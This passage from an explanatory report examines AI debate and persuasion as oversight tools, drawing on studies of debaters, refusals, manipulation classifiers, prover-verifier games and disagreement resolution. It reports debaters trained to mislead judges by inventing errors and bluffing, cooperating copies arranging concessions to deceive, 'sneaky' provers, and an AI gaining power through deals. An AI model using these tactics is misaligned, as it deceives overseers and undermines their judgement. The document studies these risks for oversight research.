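Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to defend the false answer. The team reduced the problem partly by using long stories, which usually contain something a debater can quote in favour of a tempting wrong answer. On tests of mathematics and general knowledge, a debater often couldn't build a plausible case, so it gave up or pointed out the errors in its own argument. Rephrasing part of the consultant's instructions led to concessions on a further 3% of the questions.

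A concession gives the judge the answer, which makes debate look more effective than it is. Suppose the judge is right in 70% of the debates that both sides really contest, and the debater with the false answer concedes in a share *c* of all debates. If the judge always accepts a concession, then

accuracy = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.70

When debaters concede in 20% of debates, the judge's accuracy rises to 76%. The correct side's Elo advantage grows from about 147 points to 200, although the model has not become any better at arguing for the truth. The team therefore advised other researchers to improve debaters using their win rate across both sides, rather than the judge's accuracy. Selecting for accuracy may simply produce debaters that concede more often.

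The team would have preferred "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but don't train to refuse requests or be honest. No leading company offered access to one at the time. The team tried a version of GPT-4 without any of this training, but it could hardly follow the debate's rules.

As late as 2026, Carro and colleagues feared that two truthful models might drift towards the same view and express it in different words. When they had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar science, they therefore required each debater to keep to one general position throughout. A debater defending a false claim about American policy on supersonic flight, for instance, had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed.

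Honesty training may also have made single advisers look safer than they are. When Michael and colleagues replaced weak AI consultants with skilled human ones, judges became less accurate. They suggest that AI models may be weak as dishonest consultants partly because they are trained to be helpful and honest. A model without that training could mislead people more often.

Models soon lose this reluctance when they are trained to win. In DeepMind's experiments, Kenton and colleagues told some models to mislead the judge. At first the models did this badly. The solver sometimes gave itself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", and the critic sometimes conceded to plainly wrong mathematics. Later in training, with the weakened judge, a critic with the same instructions invented arithmetic errors and often bluffed, and the judge believed it.

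These debaters are the closest thing to evidence about a limit on persuasion. Such a limit could appear to improve debate, because a model that argues badly for false answers makes the judge more accurate. But the improvement depends on the model knowing which answer is false and being unwilling to defend it.

### Is a concession a success?

An honest model arguably shouldn't defend a falsehood, so a debater that gives up may be doing what its developers want. Suppose Debater A is assigned to argue that the bridge can carry the buses. If it admits that no document covers the south end, the council officer gets the right answer quickly.

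Whether she can rely on such admissions depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a debater gives up with probability *c* whenever it has to defend an answer it disbelieves. Let *k* be the share of questions on which the model's own belief is correct, and *a* the judge's accuracy when nobody gives up. If these don't depend on each other,

accuracy = *c* × *k* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

With *a* at 70%, the formula gives these results:

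| Model's own belief is right | No concessions | Concedes half the time | Always concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 70% | 82.5% | 95% |
| 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% of the time | 70% | 60% | 50% |

Concessions help only when the model's belief is more reliable than the verdict of a contested debate. If a debater always concedes, the debate amounts to asking the model for its opinion. For example, if both copies have misread the inspection report, the one assigned to argue "no" concedes instead of rereading the report for an argument.

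The formula also assumes that the model is sincere. A model trying to deceive the officer has no reason to concede when it is defending a lie, and two cooperating copies could arrange for the one defending the true answer to concede. Researchers assign false answers partly to prepare for models like this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes this as a way to "engineer the models' misalignment." Its debaters had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, as a model with bad intentions might. If a debater concedes, the experimenters learn nothing about how the judge would cope with a determined liar.

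Outside an experiment, a developer can choose a format that allows agreement, as the 2018 proposal did. Training makes agreement harder to sustain because conceding usually reduces the critic's reward, and DeepMind's critic had almost stopped conceding by the end of training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws, but the results were no better than training without a critic.

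Taking an assigned side isn't necessarily dishonest. If the officer knows that a coin toss gave Debater A its answer, A does not deceive her by presenting the best evidence for "yes". It can quote the genuine 20-tonne rating, but it would deceive her if it invented a document or claimed that the works order covered the whole bridge. A developer could therefore forbid false statements in a debate while allowing a model to argue for conclusions it doubts. Debaters could still mislead by choosing among true statements, as Holland and colleagues warn, but this rule would weaken debate far less than one that let a model defend only what it believes.

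### Arguing against one's own opinion

A model's belief can differ from the correct answer, and experiments with answer keys usually measure only correctness. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by using questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas and whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

Researchers asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their opinions on 300 questions. They repeated each question five times and also reworded it, then dropped any question on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The models then debated one another, each arguing both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended the position they had originally taken. The same was true when a model acted as a consultant, arguing without an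 opponent.

This seems to support the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. When both debaters wrote simultaneously, the judge favoured the same position on a given question 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of who defended it. If the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, a debater would win more often when defending its own opinion, even if it argued no better for it. The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part in its decisions.

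The researchers also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare pairs of arguments written by the same model on the same question, one for the position that model held and one against it. GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments against the model's own position and rated them clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and more direct attacks on the other side. The researchers suggest that defending a position one disbelieves may take more effort and so produce a more elaborate case, as it sometimes does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

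Since both judges were AI models and the questions had no right answers, the experiment can't show which arguments would have led a person to the truth. It does suggest that a rule against models arguing for positions they don't believe could deprive judges of some of the better arguments. On a question that nobody can settle, a judge may need a good case for the side the model rejects.

Letting models choose their side would not solve this. The researchers told each model that the judge had a personality likely to disagree with it, then asked the model which position it preferred to defend. Models often abandoned their own opinion for the one the judge seemed to favour. They did this much less when they were told nothing about the judge. A developer who wants open debate to reveal what a model believes is therefore better off not telling it the judge's views.

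### What models refuse to argue for today

Of the four kinds of limit, companies already make the most visible use of training a model to refuse certain requests. The effect on debate depends on which topics the model refuses. The research organisation FAR.AI tested this coverage with 600 claims in six categories, ranging from harmless opinions to incitement to murder. It instructed the model to persuade a simulated user who said they disagreed with a claim, then counted how often the model tried, whether or not the attempt would have worked.

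*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reported that every model it compared tried to persuade the user of every harmless claim. Most also argued for conspiracy theories and for positions on controversial issues. Refusals were common only on plainly harmful subjects such as torture and human trafficking, and even there they were inconsistent. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with a harmful act, but made a persuasive case for 59 of the same 100 acts when it had to convince someone else.

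Companies have since narrowed that gap unevenly. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) tested models released over the previous six months. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the plainly harmful claims, but they refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for claims that would undermine human control of AI, up from roughly zero in earlier models. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request at its low reasoning setting, but at its high setting it attempted to persuade on only about a quarter of the plainly harmful claims.

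These models are no longer the newest, and the exact rates will have changed. But the pattern suggests that refusals of this kind would hardly affect most debates, since a model that won't recruit for a terrorist group can still argue about short stories, faulty programs or corroded bearings.

Debates about AI safety are a possible exception. Suppose an AI company wants to know whether it can safely switch off one of its monitoring systems. One debater has to argue that it can, which looks like persuading someone to weaken human control of AI. If the company's refusal training becomes stricter on that subject, the debater might refuse, and the judge would hear only one side of a debate that is important for oversight. The refusal would depend on the topic and not on the evidence, so it could block a correct answer as easily as a wrong one. But a debater's instructions differ from those in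 FAR.AI's test, and a model may be more willing to argue when it knows an opponent will reply. A developer can test whether debaters refuse by running some of these debates before relying on them.

Refusals also leave a model's skill at persuasion in place. The 2025 experiments showed this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, or training it further on a small set of examples, to remove its safeguards. Its refusal rate on five kinds of plainly harmful claim fell from between 9% and 39% to 2% or less. A developer can therefore remove the refusals from an internal debater that still argues well, but an outsider who can fine-tune the model may also be able to remove refusals meant to protect the public.

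### The limits that would do more damage

A developer that did no training for persuasion would lose the benefits of debate training, though it could still run debates between off-the-shelf models. A strict ban would also rule out picking the most convincing of several arguments, since that too optimises for the judge's approval.

Limits on persuasion would also make debate harder to test. Michael and colleagues argued that researchers will have to push debaters much harder to find out whether dishonest strategies exist that an honest opponent can't beat, and they saw this as a reason to start building AI debaters. If no developer ever trains a strong advocate, nobody will know how well judges would cope with one, and the first one they face might be a misaligned system.

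Training a model to be less persuasive could do the most damage, though how much depends on what the model loses. When judges in Khan and colleagues' debates chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was a weak case for the right one, usually because the debater had picked poor quotations. Removing only rhetorical flourishes, without affecting how the debater chooses evidence, might do no harm, but making the debater less likely to press an objection or less able to explain why a quotation matters would lead to more of these errors.

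Elasky and colleagues propose predicting whether debate will help by checking first whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge, and then whether the judge tests the critic's claims. A developer could run both checks before and after adding a limit on persuasion. If the critic's ability to recognise errors falls to the judge's level, the limit has removed the critic's advantage. If the critic still recognises errors but the judge has stopped testing its claims, the critic may no longer be explaining them well enough.

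The checks work only on problems with known answers, so they would miss damage limited to questions of policy or judgement. A critic can also pass the first check and still struggle to convince the judge, as one of DeepMind's did.

A limit can do more harm when it applies to only one debater. Suppose the council uses a public model, trained to be unpersuasive, to check the advice of a contractor's model that has no such limit. If judges would be right 76% of the time with two unlimited debaters, taking 100 Elo points from only the debater defending the truth would reduce their accuracy to 64%. Any limit that some developers adopt and others ignore would create uneven debates like this one.

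The remaining kind of limit is restricting access. This would not affect the company's own debates, but outsiders like the council might have to use weaker models or ask the company to hold debates for them.

### Keeping persuasive debaters inside the laboratory

A developer might avoid most of these problems by using persuasive debaters only for its own oversight and limiting persuasion in the models it releases. The company could still use the strongest debaters to check answers and train new models, but the public would not encounter them. If this worked, debate would not be a reason to release models without limits on persuasion.

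Debate training can teach an advocate's skill to the model that the developer plans to release. DeepMind's solver and critic, for instance, shared one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Even if a company uses only the solver's answers, those weights still contain whatever the critic learned.

It is less certain whether such skills would show up in ordinary conversation. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 1,000 persuasive arguments for harmless claims, leaving out every argument that the original collection had labelled deceptive. They then tested the model on FAR.AI's claims without telling it to persuade. The table gives the share of claims for which it tried to persuade a user who disagreed.

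| Kind of claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The original model usually gave a balanced reply, while the trained one tended to take a side. When a user said that freshly squeezed juice tasted no better than bottled, the trained model insisted that fresh juice was "simply unparalleled". In another case, it suggested that kidnapping and torture might sometimes be necessary. The increase for plainly harmful acts is small, about four claims in a hundred, but none of the training examples concerned anything harmful.

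This result is an indirect warning about debate training. The researchers trained the model to answer a user's claim with a one-sided argument, which is close to what they then tested. Debaters, by contrast, learn to argue when their instructions describe a debate and assign them a side, so the habit of one-sided argument may stay within that setting. The result also comes from one small model and one training run. A developer could check much more directly whether the habit carries over by repeating FAR.AI's test on a model before and after debate training.

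Using a separate model as the critic would reduce the problem. Kenton and colleagues note that separate weights would double the memory needed for training but would stop the two roles from interfering with each other's learning. Their unsuccessful runs with fixed critics aren't evidence against training a separate critic, because those critics were ready-made models that never learned from the solver's tactics. The company could train a separate critic alongside the solver and release only the solver.

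The solver would still be persuasive, because it is also rewarded for convincing the judge, and DeepMind's solver picked up rhetorical tricks of its own. A more complete separation would use debates only to label answers, then train a different model on the answers that survived. The released model would never have debated, although it might still pick up the style of the answers it learned from.

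Some evidence suggests that a separate model can help without special training. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a "warden" model that follows a conversation between a person and another AI system that may be trying to influence them. It reports that in simulations, an ordinary commercial model in this role, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, made the persuader significantly less successful. The paper also studied people talking to AI systems. A warden does not debate the persuader before a judge, but the result suggests that the model opposing a persuader need not be another copy of it.

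Developers can also add refusals after debate training. The low rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that developers can stop a model from arguing for most plainly harmful claims on request. It is less clear that refusals would stop a model from taking sides unasked, which is what Chang and colleagues measured, because a user who mentions a conspiracy theory in passing has made no request for the model to refuse. Refusals offer even less protection in models whose weights anyone can download, since users can train them away. To prevent this, a company would have to keep its debate-trained weights private and release a different model.

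A persuasive model used only inside the laboratory can still persuade the people who work there. In the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, the copy of the debate-trained model that advises the company's staff cannot run any code. Buhl and colleagues count this as a safety feature because a system that can only talk can do less damage, but any harm this copy did would have to come through what it persuaded someone to do.

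The developers could give the staff a more limited version, but in the sketch, debate training continues while the system is in use. If the staff's version and the debate training share the same weights, each round of training could weaken the limit, much as DeepMind's reward overrode the instruction to confirm correct solutions. The developers would have to test the limit again after each round, or train the staff's version separately and lose some of the assurance that continued debate was meant to provide. A separate model could help monitor the staff's conversations, as the wardens did, but if it were a copy of the system it was monitoring, it might have the same reasons to mislead the staff.

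## Can honest argument be kept while manipulation is trained out?

To keep debate but limit manipulation, a developer could penalise only the manipulation, which requires recognising it reliably enough to base a reward on. The developer could also change the rules of debate, rather than the debaters' language, so that manipulation no longer helps a debater win. Researchers have tried both approaches, though mostly outside debate.

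### Sorting persuasion by how it works

El-Sayed and colleagues prefer to judge the process of persuasion because its outcome depends so much on the person. Encouraging people to count calories may help one user and harm another who is already underweight, whereas gaslighting damages anyone's ability to decide. They sort the ways AI systems persuade into six mechanisms and rank them by the risk of this kind of damage:

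| Risk | Mechanism | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, posing as a human |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, scapegoating, threats |
| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism | Simulated feelings |
| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Flattery, agreeing with everything |
| Intermediate | Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring, cherry-picking |
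| Lower | Personalisation | Adapting to the user's views |

A developer can apply such a list with a *classifier*, a model that labels text. The classifier can block output that uses a listed technique, or supply a reward during training that teaches the model to avoid it. El-Sayed and colleagues report that Jigsaw, a group within Google, has already built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. In debate training, a developer could deduct reward for each technique the classifier finds, much as DeepMind did for extra words.

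The classifier has to learn from labelled examples, and the people labelling them may overlook manipulation or even rate it highly, since flattery works on raters too. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that AI debaters could help by flagging manipulation. This is partly circular if the classifier is meant to make debate trustworthy, although a judge may find "does this passage exaggerate the danger?" easier to answer than the question under debate.

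Whether an argument counts as manipulation can also depend on the reader. El-Sayed and colleagues count technical language that the audience cannot understand as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. A paragraph about metal fatigue could therefore be honest argument for an engineer but manipulation for a council officer who cannot follow it. A classifier that sees only the text cannot distinguish the two cases.

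### Training on pairs of answers

Some manipulation can be seen only by comparing two answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, point out that a writer can say a speech was well received but contained controversial claims, or that it contained controversial claims but was well received. Either sentence is fair on its own, but a model that always uses the first for one party and the second for the other is biased.

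Researchers gave models matched requests about opposing political subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had a judge model compare the answers using a list of 38 manipulative techniques. When asked to criticise two religions, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam.

They then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with two rewards and about 500 prompts for each. One reward is highest when the framing of an answer falls midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample. By itself, this would teach the model to hedge. The other reward favors direct, substantial answers and by itself would teach the model to adopt whatever slant the request invites. To discourage hedging further, they multiplied the balance reward by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer gets little reward however even-handed it is.

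Training raised the model's balance score from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. GPT-5.5 assigned the scores, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had supplied the training rewards.

The model became less slanted and more willing to make a case at the same time, which is encouraging. But AI models did all the judging, so nobody knows whether people would be misled less often. A midpoint also makes more sense for political questions than for questions about a bridge's condition. If the bridge's bearings have corroded, an honest account should be much more critical of one side. For debate, a developer might instead have the same model argue both sides and check that it applies the same standards of evidence to each.

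A model that uses fewer manipulative techniques may not have less influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model's hidden goal was to steer each person towards one option in public policy, finance or health. The researchers told some versions to use particular manipulative techniques, and gave others only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A control group read information cards that also favoured one option. The researchers measured changes in belief and whether people would then commit money.

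How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded in influencing participants, so a developer can't treat a drop in their use as evidence that a model has become less influential. The result also suggests that a debater might give up these techniques without becoming much less persuasive, although these participants heard no opponent and were not asked to reach a correct verdict.

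### True facts, chosen to mislead

El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking in their list, but every debater has to select facts. A debater limited to 150 words must leave out nearly everything in several hundred pages of records. The bridge consultant misled the officer by leaving out the corrosion at the south end, but Debater B could leave out the 20-tonne rating without misleading her because the later inspection overrides it. To tell these omissions apart, a classifier would have to identify which facts matter to the verdict, which is much of the judge's job.

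Choosing what information a judge receives can sway her even if she is perfectly rational. Economists study this in a model called *Bayesian persuasion*. Suppose an officer knows that 30 out of 100 bridges are safe, but not which ones, and approves a bridge whenever she is at least 50% sure it is safe. Without an inspection, she would approve none. A contractor offers an inspection that passes all 30 safe bridges and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, and tells her exactly how it works. A bridge that passes is then 50% likely to be safe, so the contractor gets 60 bridges approved, half of them unsafe, without lying or exploiting any bias.

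*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a small Llama model learned principles of this kind of information design through reinforcement learning. It trained against one larger Llama model, but also became more persuasive with two models it had not trained against. It remained less persuasive than the leading models of the time.

An opponent is a better defence here than a classifier, because a classifier would not flag the contractor's offer, while Debater B could ask for a stricter inspection.

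### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Never rewarding a model for convincing anyone, in the hope of avoiding manipulation, can make its reasoning harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and eventually most of its working became unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution found it much harder to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

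Their alternative is a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when instructed to be helpful and with wrong ones when instructed to be "sneaky". After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions of both kinds, using the known answers. Each new verifier learns from the tricks that fooled earlier ones, whereas the judge in DeepMind's debate experiment never changed.

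Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the audience in training had been only a small model. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, as its mistakes grew subtler, though the researchers warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed.

Training for legibility makes the model less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". According to a later account, the model scored about 60% on the mathematics problems, compared with 80% when it was rewarded only for correctness. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to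 follow.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the "translator", keeps the same answer but rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. In their experiment with small models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%, while a model trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They say the model trained in the ordinary game may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

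This approach needs an answer key, so it can't yet be used on the questions for which developers most want debate. It also needs a sneaky prover that is good at defending false answers, because the verifier improves when the prover finds its weaknesses. In the main experiment, the sneaky and helpful provers were the same model with different instructions, but a developer could train them separately, as Kirchner and colleagues did in some of their tests, and release only the helpful one.

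### Letting the debaters change their minds

Another way to reduce the reward for rhetoric is to stop asking models to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method for two models that have given different answers to a question. On each turn, both models look for the *crux*, the specific point their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns, and the judge reads the exchange. In the bridge case, Debater A might switch to "no" after learning that the works order leaves out the south end, and the officer would have one document to check.

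The researchers used 620 disputes between two models over difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. In each, exactly one model had the right answer. The judges were two much weaker models. The table shows how often the final answer was right, averaged over the three question sets and both judges.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
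|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. But debate was an easy baseline to beat, since it did no better here than choosing between the two answers at random. A judge who always picked Claude's answer in the first pair and Kimi's in the second would have beaten both methods on average.

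The judge contributed very little. The models nearly always reached agreement, and in the cases the researchers report, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. When both models agreed on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap", neither argued against it. Persuasion still mattered, but the models were now persuading each other instead of the judge. In 50% of its recorded moves, GPT-4o switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and in 36% it was talked out of the right answer.

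With the first pair of models, disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges by about 6 points, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable judge can learn from the conflict itself.

They assume that the models are honest, and say that a dishonest model would threaten both methods about equally. That seems to understate the risk to their own method. A dishonest model in a debate faces an opponent who must keep objecting, whereas in their method it can win by persuading the opponent or by refusing to change its position until the opponent gives in. They also did not train models with their method. If training rewarded agreement, two models could earn the reward by agreeing on whatever the judge would accept.

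### Checks that a person can afford to make

When a person questions a single chatbot, there is no opponent to rely on. Zhang and colleagues worked out when that person's own checks are enough. In their procedure she accepts a claim only after it has passed a set amount of checking, so a fluent explanation counts for nothing. It works under four conditions:

- Each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says.
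- She carries out each check correctly with at least some known probability.
- An honest model usually supplies what the check requires.
- She has time for enough checks.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and repeatedly checks one at random. If there are *J* requirements and she checks correctly with probability *c*, a schedule with a conflict passes each check with probability at most

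1 − *c*/*J*

With 100 requirements and *c* at 0.9, this is 0.991. To get the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, she needs 332 passes in a row, since 0.991³³² is just under 0.05. Going through the whole list twice would be quicker. That takes 200 checks and, if her mistakes are independent, misses a single conflict 1% of the time. Either way, a 10% error rate could make her reject a good schedule, because one failed check ends the review.

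Random checks are more useful when each one covers a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' example of multiplying two large tables of numbers, a quick random test catches any error at least half the time. Under their assumptions about human reliability, five such tests limit the risk of accepting a wrong result to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for redoing the multiplication once.

They have not tested the procedure on people. In simulations with a looser form of questioning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to GPQA questions, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them. Haiku accepted 9% when Sonnet was told that its questioner was a smaller model, though the difference may be due to chance. When Sonnet tried to answer correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones. Questioning doesn't help someone who cannot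 judge the replies. A model could also give accurate replies in a form that makes them harder to check, so the procedure still leaves some room for manipulation.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it restrains | What it costs | How well researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent | One-sided cases | A second model; little gain if it knows no more than the judge | Many experiments with people and AI judges; mixed results |
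| Verified quotes | Invented evidence | Needs an agreed source; misses selective quotation | Short stories, with people and AI judges |
| Word limits | Padding | Room for explanation | DeepMind's mathematics training |
| Free choice of side | Defending answers the model rejects | The judge may miss a good case for the other side | AI judges only |
| Juries | One judge's quirks | More verdicts; little gain if the judges share errors | AI panels; small groups of people |
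| Penalties for listed tricks | Slanted framing, fearmongering and similar | Risk of evasive answers; misses selective facts | One small model on political topics |
| Prover-verifier games | Solutions a weaker model can't check | Some accuracy; needs an answer key | School mathematics, with some human checking |
| Disagreement resolution | Defending a lost point | No objection once both models are wrong | 620 disputes, AI judges, no training |
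| Prescribed checks | Relying on fluent explanations | Often a great many checks | Proofs; loosely related simulations |

A developer can combine several of these methods. A debate between opponents can easily include verified quotes and word limits, and the developer could also penalise listed tricks. The main remaining danger would then be selective use of true facts, and the opponent would be the main defence against it. Disagreement resolution is harder to combine with debate because it removes the opponent's reason to keep objecting.

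### Persuasion that needs no tricks

Even if all of this worked, it would not address Binder's worry about AI systems that gain influence by offering people deals that benefit them. Binder treats rational persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become, and expects that bound to be well above human ability.

The example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the position had almost no formal power. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable and persuaded senators to swap theirs for seats they valued more. Each swap added to his influence, although many senators disliked and distrusted him. An AI system could arrange such deals among far more people. Anyone who refused a deal would lose its benefit and barely slow the system, so people could accept one good deal after another and end up with a concentration of power that none of them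 wanted.

Shaping would not prevent this. Suppose an AI adviser truthfully shows an engineer that giving it access to more of the company's systems would save her a day a week. A classifier would detect no false claim or appeal to fear. El-Sayed and colleagues count a threat to withhold benefits as manipulation, but Johnson rarely needed to threaten senators, because they knew they might lose future favours if they displeased him.

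The evidence for Binder's view is suggestive. Facts persuaded people most in the large British study of political conversations, and Akbulut and colleagues cite similar findings from the United States, Canada and Poland. But those experiments measured political opinions, not willingness to make deals, and the most persuasive models in the British study got many of their facts wrong. Johnson also cajoled and harassed people, so his career is not purely an example of rational persuasion.

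The argument applies much more to advisers than to debaters. A judge has one question to decide, and the organisers can forbid debaters to offer her anything or to learn who she is. If both debaters become superhuman at finding true and relevant reasons, the judge should benefit. For the wider world, Binder considers competition between AI systems as a safeguard, along with a "guardian-angel" AI that would compare offers on a person's behalf. But Binder doubts that the competition would stay even, because a small lead in finding good deals could grow. In a debate, the developer can keep the sides even by using two copies of one model, which nobody can do for a whole economy.

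It is also unclear whether suppressing persuasion would limit the kind of influence Binder describes. Johnson's power came from knowing what people wanted and being able to give it to them. A model trained to be unpersuasive could still state the terms of a good offer, and the engineer would need little convincing to accept one that saved a day a week. Developers would do more to limit this influence by restricting what a system may remember about people, what it may offer them, and what access it may accept in return.
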